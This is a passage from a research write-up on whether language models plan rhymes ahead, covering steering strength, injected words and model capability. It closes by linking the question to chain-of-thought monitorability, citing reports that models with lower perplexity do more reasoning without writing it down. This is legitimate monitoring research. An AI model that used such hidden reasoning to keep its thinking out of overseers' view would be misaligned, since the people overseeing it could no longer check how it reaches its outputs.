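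Steering strength is another possible explanation. Jacopin notes that the Haiku study gives no numerical strength, and found that the best value for the small models ranged from 1 to 25. The composition test used a single strength for each model and transcoder, and in three of the four cases that was the value that best made the model write the word immediately. Weaker steering might have left the opening unchanged and influenced the ending. The results for "can" count against this, because 350 of those steered lines didn't contain the word, and none of them ended in its rhyme.

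The experiments also injected different kinds of words. Jacopin's models were given "around", "can" and "that", which often begin a line of verse, and "can" and "that" seldom end one. "Green" and "rabbit", which were injected into Haiku, are much more natural endings. Jacopin's models were also base models that rhymed only after a lead-in of several lines of verse. A closer comparison would inject a common noun into a small model that rhymes reliably, if such a model exists.

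Of these explanations, limited ability seems the most likely reason Gemma 2 2B didn't use the line break, since neither the features nor the strength can explain the patching result. The words that came out too early are probably due more to Jacopin's choice of features and words.

### More capable models

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku or any model in Jacopin's tests. For verse, the closest evidence about them comes from the "mouse" experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, where the new target lasted to the end of the line about half the time.

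Other research suggests that models do more reasoning without writing it down as their basic training improves. That training is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in a base model, and some changes in architecture, improve its reasoning without written steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

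A model could do much more computation for each token, enough to solve problems without written steps, and still look up its rhyme at the end of the line instead of keeping it in reserve for eight words. But the trend makes it risky to assume that current models are as limited as Gemma 2 2B. Architecture could matter too. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. If Jacopin's hypothesis about depth is right, such a model might gain the depth it needs to commit to a rhyme without more layers.
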